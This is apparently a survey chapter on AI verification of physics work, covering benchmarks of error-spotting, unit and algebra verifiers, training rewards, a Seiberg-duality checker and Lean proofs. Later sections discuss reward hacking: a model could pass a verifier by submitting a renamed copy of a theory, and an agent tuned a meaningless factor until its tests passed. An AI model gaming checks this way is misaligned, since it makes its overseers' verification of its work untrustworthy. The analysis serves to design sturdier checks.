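Current models are much better at checking short calculations. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on the work of hospital physicists, such as calculating radiation doses and shielding thickness. The models saw either a colleague's complete worksheet or only the final result. Half the cases contained one planted error and the rest were correct, so the test measured both missed errors and false alarms.

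| Model | Worksheet: errors missed | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: errors missed | Result only: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10% | 3% | 5% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 5% | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5% | 42% | 8% | 36% |
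| Mistral Large 3 | 4% | 67% | 10% | 85% |

Mistral Large 3's results show why a test needs to include correct worksheets. The model caught 96% of the errors but rejected two thirds of the correct worksheets. A benchmark that counted only the errors found would have rated it above GPT-6 Luna.

Most of the planted errors were large, with 85% changing the result by at least 5%. A simple rule that flagged unusually high or low results, without doing any calculation, would have caught 37% of the errors.

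When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong. At the rates in the table for results alone, Claude Opus 5.5 would catch 99 of the errors and raise 396 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would point to a real error.

Some of the alarms that counted as false were reasonable. Nusrat found after the test that some of the shielding problems did not specify a factor. In four cases, a model rejected a worksheet and proposed the value that follows from worked examples in the official report on shielding. Abram had expected automatic grading to get ambiguous cases like these wrong.

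One of Nusrat's planted errors is algebraically consistent and physically wrong. It concerns monitor units, which measure how much radiation a treatment machine delivers. The clinic calibrates the machine at a distance of 100 + d centimetres from the source, where d is the depth at which the dose is greatest. The treatment is aimed at a point 100 centimetres away. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so each monitor unit delivers more dose at the treatment point than at the calibration point, by a factor of

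((100 + d)/100)².

For d = 1.5 cm, the factor is 1.03. A physicist who leaves it out will prescribe 3% too many monitor units. A dimensional check can't detect the omission, and the rest of the worksheet follows correctly without the factor.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 left this factor out in 19 of its own 20 calculations of this type. Five of them included a claim that the correction was unnecessary, which suggests missing knowledge rather than carelessness. With more reasoning effort, it still left the factor out in 14 of 20.

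Nusrat then planted this omission in 20 worksheets. Three of the strongest models caught it every time, while three weaker ones each accepted 16 to 18 of the wrong worksheets. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, had included the factor in 17 of its own 20 calculations, so it could evidently supply the factor but usually missed its omission in someone else's work. Claude Opus 5.5 failed in the same way, but less often. It included the factor in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 wrong answers when shown only the colleague's result.

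The test was exploratory and covered a single error, but it suggests a simple precaution. A model could solve the problem before it sees the colleague's answer, and an ordinary program could then compare the two numbers. This would probably have exposed all six wrong answers that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted, just as Astra's independent answers led the TheoPhysEval experts to discover their own mistakes.

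## Tests of automatic checkers built from physical constraints

A physical check can test a colleague's answer without anyone having to solve the problem again. Several researchers have written verifiers that run such checks automatically. The simplest check the units in a solution, and the most ambitious one tests whether two theories of particle physics could describe the same world. Most of the experiments used models that were small or already old by late 2026, so their success rates will soon be out of date. The findings about what each check can detect should last longer, because they depend mainly on the check itself.

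### Units and arithmetic

The verifier in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks a solution one step at a time. The model has to write each step in a fixed format that names an operation, such as "calculate kinetic energy", its input quantities, and the result with its unit. The verifier then repeats the calculation and accepts the step if the number agrees to one part in 100,000 and the unit is right, treating joules and kg·m²/s² as the same unit.

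Suppose the question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The answer is ½ × 2 × 3², or 9 joules. A model that calculates the momentum instead gets 6 kg·m/s, and the step passes because the value and unit are correct for momentum. Zi and colleagues say that their verifier guarantees correct execution of the calculations it covers but not scientific correctness.

Comparing the final unit with the unit the answer should have would catch this mistake, since kg·m/s is not a unit of energy. But comparing units cannot catch a step that uses an object's initial velocity instead of its final one. Torigoe's students made this kind of error when they put the tortoise's speed into a formula for the hare's.

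Zi and colleagues trained a second model to catch such steps by judging whether a calculation suits the problem. They needed wrong steps that pass the program's checks, so they had GPT-5.2 suggest a different formula or swap one variable for another of the same kind. A solver then recomputed the numbers so that the false step balanced. They made 140,000 of these false steps.

On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the second model scored 68.8 out of 100 alone and 74.2 with the program. On harder science questions, adding the program raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average. Zi and colleagues infer that models' failures in physics come mostly from faulty units and unverified calculations. The experiment can't establish this, because the program checks format, arithmetic and units together, and nobody measured the effect of the unit check separately.

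The verifier also cannot check some of the steps that depend most on physical judgement. Its library of operations covers 94.2% of the steps in the benchmark solutions. The program gives no verdict on the rest, such as explaining why friction is negligible, so only the second model's assessment counts. Whether friction is neglected determines which formulas apply, so if that decision is wrong, every later step can still pass. A small model extracts the given quantities from the question, which it did correctly in 95.2% of cases. In the others, the program may confirm calculations that are correct but use the wrong inputs.

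### Units as a training reward

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) tested the effect of including a check on units in a model's training. Yang used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Yang's recommended version gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. For comparison, Yang also tried a version with bonuses for features that good solutions tend to have.

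| Feature of the attempt | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 1 |
| Final answer in a marked box | 0.10 |
| At least one unit, and every unit on the program's list | 0.15 |
| A fraction that an algebra program can read | 0.20 |
| Energy or momentum fails to balance by more than 5% (on problems with the necessary data) | −0.25 |

The total could not exceed 1. The bonus for units is much weaker than a dimensional check. The program looks for numbers followed by units and gives the bonus if it recognizes all the units. It doesn't compare the units with the quantity in the question, or compare the two sides of an equation. A solution that gives a force as 42 kg would therefore get the bonus.

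Yang works through a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. An attempt that answers 42.0, with units and a readable fraction, earns 0.45 points. Another that answers 19.8, just outside the 1% tolerance, earns only 0.25 because it has no readable fraction. Training compares each attempt's score with its group's average, which is 0.625 in Yang's example of eight attempts, four of them correct. The answer of 42.0 scores 0.175 below the average and the answer of 19.8 scores 0.375 below, so training discourages 19.8 about twice as strongly, even though it is much closer to the correct answer.

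The effect is worse when no attempt is correct. If the group had contained only the four wrong attempts, which scored 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 and 0, the average would have been 0.25. The answer of 42.0 would have been above average, and training would have made it more likely. With the simple reward, all four would have scored zero and training on them would not have changed the model, which is better than making neatly written wrong answers more likely.

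Yang trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with each reward and tested it on four sets of open-ended problems.

| Test | Before training | With bonuses | Correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 23.3% | 32.2% |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3% | 40.5% | 45.4% |
| PhysOlym-A (olympiad problems) | 8.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| PhysUniBench (open-ended) | 35.3% | 37.7% | 37.0% |

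These results fit the worked example but are weak evidence. Yang reports only one training run with the bonuses. Two more runs with the simple reward scored roughly 11 points higher on PhysReason than the run in the table, so chance differences between runs can be as large as the effect. Yang also did not remove the bonuses one at a time, and the bonus for fractions may have done more harm than the one for units.

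### Recomputing the algebra

A verifier can also redo the symbolic steps of a derivation. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to choose among 50 attempts at each problem in TPBench, a set of theoretical physics problems ranging up to research level. A language model divides a solution into steps, writes a short program for each calculation using the algebra package SymPy, and compares the output with the solution's result. A typical solution had about eight steps, and the model wrote programs for 83% of the steps.

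The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both wrote and checked the solutions.

| How the answer was chosen | Second-hardest level (14 problems) | Hardest level (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Asking the model which solutions are correct | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| SymPy verifier | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| A perfect choice | 85.7% | 63.6% |

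Seven of the hardest problems had a correct answer among the 50 attempts. The verifier picked a correct answer for six of them, and the most common answer was right for four. At the next difficulty level down, the verifier did worse than taking the most common answer, by one problem in 14. Gao and colleagues also say that some of the benefit comes from having a model reread each step, and they did not separate this from the benefit of the algebra.

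One example concerns the clumps of dark matter called halos. Let δ be the fraction by which the density of matter at some place exceeds the average. In the problem, the number of halos there is proportional to 1 + bδ, where b is a constant, with negative values replaced by zero because the number of halos can't be negative. The values of δ follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The task is to find the effective bias, which measures how strongly the number of halos responds to a change in density over a large region.

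One attempt needed the integral of δ times its probability, taken over the values for which 1 + bδ is positive. It gave

(σ²/√(2π)) e^(−1/(2b²σ²)).

The verifier recomputed the integral and found that the first factor should contain σ, not σ². It found a similar error in another integral. Since δ and σ are pure numbers, an ordinary dimensional check would have missed both errors.

A limiting case reveals the problem without any integration. If σ is tiny, 1 + bδ is practically never negative, so replacing negative values with zero changes nothing and the effective bias must be b. The attempt's final formula instead approaches bσ, which goes to zero. The verifier's instructions required it to recompute every calculation but did not include tests like this. Recomputing is still useful because it shows which step is wrong, but the limit would work even if the integral were too hard for SymPy.

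According to Gao and colleagues, the verifier handles ordinary algebra, derivatives and standard integrals, but only partly handles approximations and limits. It can't check general tensor calculations in relativity or advanced path integrals in quantum field theory. It sometimes penalized correct solutions because it couldn't verify a step.

Checking the algebra also can't reveal a false starting assumption. SymPy would confirm every step that follows from wrongly setting the tension in the string equal to the hanging block's weight. The model that runs SymPy might flag the error, but that check is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

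### Running a derivation with different inputs

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models against physical laws, opens with a derivation based on a false premise. A ball slides along a level rail from A to B, then down a quarter-circle of radius R into a region with a uniform electric field E. A model took the height difference between A and B to be R, although the rail was level, and found that the square of the ball's speed was −gR, which is impossible because the square of a real speed can't be negative. The model noticed the contradiction and removed it by declaring that E was zero, instead of looking for the mistake.

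The paper's method tests solutions against a library of 147 templates of physical laws, such as conservation of energy. The researchers extracted the laws from the reference solutions of PhysReason, a set of 1,200 physics problems. For each training problem, a language model selects the relevant laws, fills in the problem's quantities and writes a set of tests. The model being trained writes its solution as a rough program, which a small model translates into code that the tests can run.

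Some tests check whether the computed quantities obey a law, for example whether the work done on the ball equals the change in its kinetic energy. Others check whether parts of the solution agree with each other, such as a position and the speed and acceleration that should have led to it. The remaining tests change an input, rerun the solution and see how the output changes. For example, the ball's speed at the end of the arc should grow as the square root of the radius R, so increasing R by 10% should increase the speed by about 4.9%.

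This last kind of test automates the check of functional dependence. It could reject the two-block formula with squared masses by doubling a very small m₂, but only if the tests included that change. A test that only required the acceleration to rise with m₂ would accept the formula.

When a solution ran properly and produced the correct answer, the tests gave it full credit 89.7% of the time and rejected it completely 4.9% of the time. They approved wrong answers more often than they completely rejected correct ones, with a false-positive rate of 15.8%.

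The wrongly approved solution concerns an electrical circuit with a resistance R, an inductance L and a capacitance C. Such a circuit responds most strongly near one frequency, and its bandwidth is the distance between the two frequencies at which the power falls to half its maximum. Those frequencies are

√(R²/(4L²) + 1/(LC)) ± R/(2L),

so the bandwidth is R/L. The model calculated both frequencies and their difference correctly, but wrote R/(2L) in its final answer. The tests examined the calculated difference, not the written formula, and gave full marks. Testing how the written formula responds to R and L would not have helped either, because half the correct bandwidth rises and falls in exactly the same proportion.

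The unfairly marked solution was about a gas that goes through a cycle of compression, expansion and cooling. If Q is the heat the gas absorbs and W is the work it does, its internal energy changes by Q − W. Some textbooks instead define W as the work done *on* the gas and write Q + W. The model used the second convention consistently and got every answer right, but the tests were written for the first, so the solution failed four of nine tests and scored 0.56. A sound verifier therefore has to identify which convention a solution uses.

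Many low scores came from coding problems rather than physics. The tests gave zero to 19.4% of all attempts, almost always because the translated code crashed or its variable names did not match those the tests required.

### Whether training on physical tests improves physics

Despite these errors, the tests appear to have been useful in training. The full reward gives 40% of its weight to the physical tests, 40% to how well the model's description of the situation matches the reference solution, and 20% to the final answer. With this reward, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct improved from 30.0% to 47.9% on PhysReason problems kept out of training. Training on final answers alone brought it to 32.8%, and the best of several rewards based on another model's scores to 37.1%. Rewarding only the physical tests and the final answer brought it to 45.3%.

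A language model that had no part in the physical tests graded these final answers, so the improvement is not just skill at passing the tests. Part of the improvement could come from the worked examples from an earlier stage of training, which the researchers had rewritten in the new format. But a model given the rewritten examples and trained on a grader's opinion scored only 32.9%.

This result seems to conflict with *Physics-R1*, where partial credit for wrong answers made training less effective. Here, the tests gave some credit to 64.1% of wrong attempts. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two experiments gave credit for different things. A solution can include a recognized unit without any correct physics, but it usually can't satisfy conservation of energy, or respond correctly to a larger radius, unless part of its physics is right. This explanation is a guess,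 because the experiments used different models, training examples and tests, and nobody has compared their rewards directly.

The method can't check new research as it stands, because it uses the reference solution and the correct answer to write its tests. These exist for exam problems but not for open questions.

### Two theories that should be the same

*DUALITY CERT* (Yu, 2026), first released in July 2026, presents a verifier built from consistency checks that theoretical physicists already use. It checks claims of Seiberg duality, the idea that two theories with different particles and forces can behave identically at low energies. Physicists have no experimental data to test such a claim, and to Yu's knowledge, no one has stated it formally in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The original evidence for Seiberg duality was that the two theories agree on quantities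 that equivalent theories must share.

One of these quantities is easy to calculate by hand. An example is a theory that resembles the one for quarks and gluons, with three colours (the charges of the strong force) and five flavours, or types, of quark. Its proposed partner has two colours, five flavours of "dual quark", and 25 extra particles called mesons, one for each pairing of a quark flavour with an antiquark flavour. Both theories are supersymmetric, so every particle has a counterpart of the opposite class. Each particle has an R-charge, a number that describes how it behaves under a particular symmetry.

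The sum of the R-charges of all the fermions, the class of particles that includes quarks, is the same at every energy. Two theories that become identical at low energies must therefore have the same sum. This is an example of 't Hooft anomaly matching.

The symmetry survives quantum effects only if the number of colours plus the number of flavours times the quark's R-charge is zero, and this condition fixes the R-charges. With three colours and five flavours, 3 + 5x = 0, so the quark's R-charge x is −3/5. With two colours and the same five flavours, it is −2/5. A meson corresponds to a quark and an antiquark together, so its fermion has R-charge −1/5.

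| Theory | Fermions | Number | R-charge of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | Partners of the gluons | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| | Quarks and antiquarks | 30 | −3/5 | −18 |
| | **Total** | | | **−10** |
| Two colours | Partners of the gluons | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | Dual quarks and antiquarks | 20 | −2/5 | −8 |
| | Partners of the mesons | 25 | −1/5 | −5 |
| | **Total** | | | **−10** |

The totals agree although the lists of particles are different. Without the mesons, the second total would be −5 and the claim would have to be false. The sums of the cubes of the R-charges must also agree. Both are 1.52, but the second would be 1.72 without the mesons. This check is much more demanding than comparing units because it relates two separate descriptions, and a wrong factor of 2 in the number of particles would usually make the totals disagree.

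DualityCert calculates these sums exactly, along with related ones that must cancel within each theory. It also checks that every term in the superpotential, a formula that specifies how the particles interact, has the required total R-charge of 2. In the example, one term joins a meson to a dual quark and a dual antiquark. Each charge in this formula is one higher than that of the corresponding fermion, so the total is 4/5 + 3/5 + 3/5 = 2.

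Another check compares the central charge, which roughly measures how many independent ways a theory has to vary. The formula is

a = (3/32)(3 × sum of cubes − sum),

which gives 1.365 for both theories. Since this number depends only on two sums that the program has already compared, its agreement adds no new evidence. Several passes in a verifier's report can therefore amount to a single test.

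The remaining check tests the interactions in more detail by comparing the theories' chiral rings, which are collections of certain combinations of fields. Deleting the term that joins the mesons to the dual quarks does not change the particles or their charges, so the sums still match. But the interactions make some of the combinations equivalent, and without that term there would be fewer such relations, which lets physicists detect the change.

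DualityCert runs a simplified version of this comparison on combinations up to a limited size. For many theories, it measures size by the number of fields in a combination. Yu points out that this number can differ between equivalent theories, because a meson in one may correspond to a pair of quarks in the other. A mismatch here is therefore only a warning, whereas a mismatch in the sums disproves the equivalence.

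### What a certificate means

DualityCert has a list of 23 checks and issues a certificate if a claim passes at least one and fails none. For a typical valid claim in Yu's experiments, it judged 11 and recorded the other 12 without a verdict. Those 12 include physically important tests that the program does not yet implement, such as whether the theories still match after some of the particles are made heavy. The program also takes the R-charges from the claim instead of working out which ones the theories would have at low energies.

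The certificate therefore means that the program found no inconsistency in what it tested. Yu says that it does not prove a duality, and that no finite number of matching quantities could. The same problem arose with the blocks and the string, where a wrong formula passed every test in the table. A list of the checks that ran is more useful to a physicist than the word "certified", because it shows which errors could remain.

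Yu's benchmark can't measure how often the verifier misses a false claim. Yu made false claims by altering one theory in a valid pair, but kept an alteration only if the verifier rejected the result. Yu discarded 52 candidates because the verifier's verdict was not the expected one. Some of these may have been false claims that passed, or changes that made no physical difference, but Yu does not count them separately.

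### Repairing broken claims

The final set contained 145 broken claims. In 38, Yu had deleted a term from the superpotential, and in 13 a term had the wrong sign. Another 52 had altered R-charges, and 42 had the wrong number of colours in one part of the theory. Yu asked two Chinese models, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Plus, to repair the second theory in each claim. Yu fixed the method of analysis in advance and ran the whole experiment three times.

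| Attempts and feedback | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Up to five, told only that the last one failed | 16.6% | 14.0% |
| Up to five, with neutral labels for the failed conditions | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| Up to five, with the failed conditions named | 14.7% | 22.8% |
| Up to 11 independent attempts | 41.8% | 17.0% |

Letting the models try again raised the success rate by 8.3 points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 points for Qwen-Plus, even though the only feedback was that the previous attempt had failed. This shows that the verifier is useful for recognizing a successful attempt. The models may not have learned from the failures, because more attempts alone give more chances to succeed.

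Naming the failed condition in the feedback, for example as "global anomaly matching", had mixed results. To measure the effect of the name itself, Yu compared this with feedback that listed the same number of failures under labels such as "obligation-1". The names helped Qwen-Plus by 6.4 points. The measured effect for DeepSeek-Chat was zero, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, so a small effect is still possible. Yu later tested a third model, MiniMax-M2.5, and again detected no benefit.

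The feedback identified which condition had failed but withheld the numbers, which may be why it helped less than one might expect. In the example with the mesons, it would have reported a mismatch without revealing that the sums were −10 and −5, which differ by exactly the mesons' contribution. A model would have had to calculate both sums to use the hint. Yu tried more detailed feedback on DeepSeek-Chat in a small exploratory test, but the claims had two errors each and were so hard that no method repaired more than 7% of them.

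The best way to use the verifier also differed between the models. DeepSeek-Chat did far better when it made up to 11 separate attempts and the program selected any that passed. Qwen-Plus gained more from feedback. About a third of the sequences with named conditions ended in a reply that the program could not use, so some of the failures were not errors in physics.

### Passing the check without solving the problem

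A model could solve the repair task trivially by replacing the second theory with a copy of the first, because every theory is equivalent to itself and all the quantities would match. Yu had the program reject exact copies, but the paper describes no rule against a copy with renamed fields, which would be just as trivial. The paper also doesn't report how many of the successful repairs are genuine dualities, because Yu defined success as passing the verifier.

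Yu took another precaution that would be useful elsewhere. For 111 of the 145 claims, the final test compared larger combinations of fields than the tests the model received feedback on, so a repair that worked only for the small combinations would fail. For the other 34 claims, the two tests were the same.

Using a verifier to choose among many attempts is enough to cause this problem, even if the model wasn't trained against the verifier and isn't trying to fool it. Suppose that 50 of 100 solutions are correct, 40 have faulty units, and 10 have the right units but use the wrong velocity. Discarding the solutions with faulty units raises the share of correct ones from 50% to 83%. But the 10 wrong solutions that remain all have the right units, so a reviewer who checks the units again learns nothing more about whether a solution is correct.

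In practice, such errors get past the TPBench verifier. In 31% of the problems at the two hardest levels, solutions with different answers tied for the best score, though at most one of the answers could be right. A language model then had to choose between them, and Gao and colleagues found in tests of a simpler verifier that such choices were little better than chance.

An agent can also adjust its work until it passes the tests, as Nguyen's did with the arbitrary factor α in its cosmology software. The problem was exposed by asking what the factor meant, which was not one of the tests. It therefore makes sense to keep some physical checks out of training and feedback and use them only on the finished work. DualityCert already has a suitable one, an optional comparison of the two theories' superconformal indices, which count certain quantum states in much more detail than the sums of R-charges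 do. Running it on the repaired claims would give a better idea of how many were only adjusted to pass the verifier.

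## Machine-checked proof and the physics it leaves unchecked

A proof assistant gives a much stronger guarantee than DualityCert's certificate, because it accepts a derivation only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules of logic. It rejects a step that drops a sign or factor, and nobody has to choose a test case that would expose the error. If a proof assistant such as Lean can check derivations in physics, it may not matter whether the AI that wrote them attaches any meaning to its symbols.

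### Kinetic energy in Lean

Every object in Lean has a type, which is roughly the kind of thing it is. The number ½, for example, can have the type "real number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. As *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author claims, which is a mechanical task.

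*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026), an October survey of the field, illustrates machine-checked proof by proving that no particle has negative kinetic energy. It defines a particle as three items: a real number called mass, a real number called velocity, and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. It defines kinetic energy as ½ × mass × velocity².

The proof takes three commands. The first replaces "kinetic energy" with its formula, the second brings in the fact that the mass is positive, and the third applies a built-in rule about signs. Since ½ and the mass are positive and a square can't be negative, the product can't be negative, and Lean marks the proof as complete.

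Lean would accept the same proof if the two numbers were called "price" and "temperature". But the proof needs the condition on the mass. Without it, the definition would allow a mass of −1 kg, which at 1 m/s would have a kinetic energy of −½ joule. Physicists often leave such conditions unwritten. Redish's students misapplied Einstein's equation for the photoelectric effect to light that frees no electrons. In Lean, the theorem can include the condition that the light frees electrons, and then nobody can apply the theorem without proving that the condition holds.

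Types can also include dimensions. In *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025) define a dimension as a rule that assigns an exponent to each base dimension. Velocity has exponent 1 for length, −1 for time and 0 for mass. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them.

The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar system in an online discussion, *physical units* (Walck, 2025). In Tao's code, documented as *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*, each quantity's type includes its dimensions, so mass times speed automatically has the same type as momentum. An equation between a force and a momentum has different types on its two sides, so Lean rejects it before anyone tries to prove it. In the problem of the block on the table and the hanging weight, this system, like any dimensional check, would rule out g/m₁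 as the acceleration but not m₁g/(m₁ + m₂).

### Correct steps without meaning

Lean would have caught several of the errors that physicists found in derivations by AI. It would reject a proof that crosses out integrals without a valid reason, swaps the order of x and p in quantum mechanics, or offers a "verification" whose coefficients don't follow from the paper's formulas. These checks require no physical intuition, and they are the same whoever wrote the proof. Krippendorf and colleagues say one can essentially trust a proof by AI if it compiles, proves the intended statement, leaves no gaps and uses only accepted axioms.

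AI can now produce such proofs on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and released a Lean proof with the paper. Closer to everyday theoretical physics, Douglas and colleagues used AI coding assistants to construct a simple quantum field in Lean and prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms.

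Formal proof has also exposed a mistake that physicists had missed for 20 years. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that the main theorem of a widely cited 2006 paper is false. The 2006 paper studies a theory with two Higgs doublets, where the standard theory has one. Tooby-Smith was adding standard results to Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean, and chose this one because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error. (Physlib grew out of an earlier library called PhysLean and is separate from the library of the same name in *Lean4Physics* (2025).)

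The theorem concerns whether the potential energy of the fields is stable, meaning that it can't fall without limit. One can write this energy as

V = KJ₂ + K²J₄,

where K is the overall size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on how the two fields are arranged relative to each other. The 2006 paper claimed that V is stable if every arrangement has either a positive J₄, or a J₄ of zero and a J₂ that isn't negative. This sounds right, because the K² term dominates when K is large. It is also true of each arrangement taken alone. But when J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy for that arrangement is −J₂²/(4J₄), and nothing prevents this minimum from getting lower and lower as the arrangement changes.

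This happens in Tooby-Smith's counterexample, which includes a series of arrangements, each labelled by an angle θ, with J₂ = −sin θ and J₄ = (1 − cos θ)². At θ = 0, both are zero and so is the energy. At θ = 0.1 radians, the lowest energy is about −100, and at 0.01 it is about −10,000. The potential meets the 2006 condition but has no lowest value.

Singh's professors made a related mistake about the wheel on a frictionless floor. A physicist could have found the error in the Higgs paper without Lean by checking what happens near θ = 0 as well as at it, but Tooby-Smith found no sign in the literature that anyone had found it. In practice, the error affects only borderline potentials, and many later papers avoid it because they consider only the K² term.

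Tooby-Smith argues that formal verification should become the gold standard for physics papers, since this paper was one of the first research papers that anyone tried to formalize and it contained an error. A single paper can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a widely cited paper can contain one, so its steps still need to be checked.

### What Lean takes on trust

Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether a proof establishes a formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether its assumptions suit the system. Lean checks only the first.

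Lean would therefore accept the false result a = m₂g/m₁ for the two blocks, because it follows from T = m₁a and the mistaken assumption that T = m₂g. In Schwartz's project, Claude carried over a formula from a different physical system, and that formula could also have entered a Lean proof as an assumption.

Adding the correct law, m₂g − T = m₂a, to the assumptions would make matters worse. Then a must be zero, so T and m₂g are zero too, which contradicts m₂ and g being positive. From a contradiction, one can prove anything, so Lean would accept any formula for the acceleration. Showing that at least one real or imagined system satisfies all the assumptions would rule out such a contradiction.

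Physlib states its assumptions as conditions of each theorem, which makes them easier to inspect. Contributors start from the equations a physicist would use for the problem and prove what follows, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. Others can later derive those starting equations from a deeper theory.

Approximations need the same kind of judgement. *Bridging Scales* (Yang, 2026) sketches how one step of an approximation in quantum mechanics might look in Lean. Just stating the step requires naming conditions that a calculation by hand would leave implicit, such as limits on how fast certain quantities vary. But a validly derived approximation can still miss the effect of interest. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to a particle hitting a steep barrier, it predicted that almost all of the wave would bounce back. The full quantum theory predicts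 that about half gets through, an effect known as the Klein paradox.

A theorem whose proof uses no approximation may still be about an idealized system. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. The equations would stop describing real water before any quantity became infinite, so OpenAI's theorem does not imply that a quantity will become infinite in a glass of water.

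### Formal proofs of something else

Translating an argument into Lean can change it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the Lean proof is not evidence that the original argument was correct.

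Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5. The other is in an estimate of the effect of pressure. The written estimate depends on the size of the difference between two velocities, while the Lean estimate also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space and is proved differently.

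These differences don't affect the Lean theorem, which has its own complete proof. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. The lack of verification matters to a physicist who wants to reuse an estimate from the written paper, but not to one who needs only the final theorem.

A mistranslated theorem or definition is more serious. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been formalized. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a Lean user named Jack McCarthy looked through that book's statements and judged 0% of them accurate. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI models.

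A definition can be wrong without causing an error message. Suppose a text refers to the smallest natural number n for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses it will compile and treat n as 0. Lean's mathematical library has a similar convention for real numbers. Using it to define the lowest energy of Tooby-Smith's unstable potential would give 0, although the energy has no lower bound.

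Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible text, whether a faithful translation exists. The proof relies on specially constructed texts, so it provides little evidence of how often a model would mistranslate an ordinary physics paper. The Meta case is better evidence, though it concerns mathematics and a system from early 2026.

### Conclusions from data

Much of physics consists of drawing conclusions from noisy measurements, where formal proof is less useful. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a July review of verification in fundamental physics, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out that AI agents in mathematics can explore freely because Lean catches their failures. They argue that data analyses have no comparable check, since their correctness is probabilistic, depends on the field and often becomes clear only in hindsight.

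One example is software that picks out a certain kind of particle jet. If it finds 60% of them instead of 80%, the lower efficiency means physicists need more data, but their conclusions are still valid as long as they know the correct figure. Suppose it finds 600 jets. At 60%, there were 1,000 in total, but physicists who believe the figure is 80% will infer 750. Lean could confirm that 600 divided by 0.8 is 750, but it can't supply the efficiency, which may differ between the real detector and the simulation physicists used to estimate it.

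Grosso and colleagues recommend that AI agents develop their analyses on simulated data and use the real data only for the final test. This keeps an agent from adjusting its method until a chance fluctuation looks like a discovery. But a simulation can misrepresent the detector or the physics. Physicists can also test a method on real data where they expect no new signal, but that expectation may be wrong. They can't fully test a method on phenomena that nobody has observed.

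### Who should check what

The evidence suggests using a proof assistant to check the steps of a derivation, because it does this more reliably than any reader. Physical checks are most useful for the starting equations, the definitions and the choice of approximation, which the proof assistant takes as given. For conclusions from data, physicists also need measurements and statistical tests.

The two kinds of checking can be combined. Krippendorf and colleagues describe testing a formal definition by proving that it has the right special cases, symmetries and limits, much as programmers run small tests on new code. Someone who had defined the acceleration of the two blocks as m₁g/(m₁ + m₂) would be unable to prove that it is zero when m₂ is zero. Lean carries out the check exactly, but a person or a model still has to choose what to check.

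Krippendorf and colleagues also warn about theorems that sound like physical results but follow immediately from a definition that already contains them. Proving such a theorem is circular and tests nothing. According to the survey, AI is good at generating tests of definitions but still weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. A poor definition may not produce an error message that the model can learn from, as a failed proof does.

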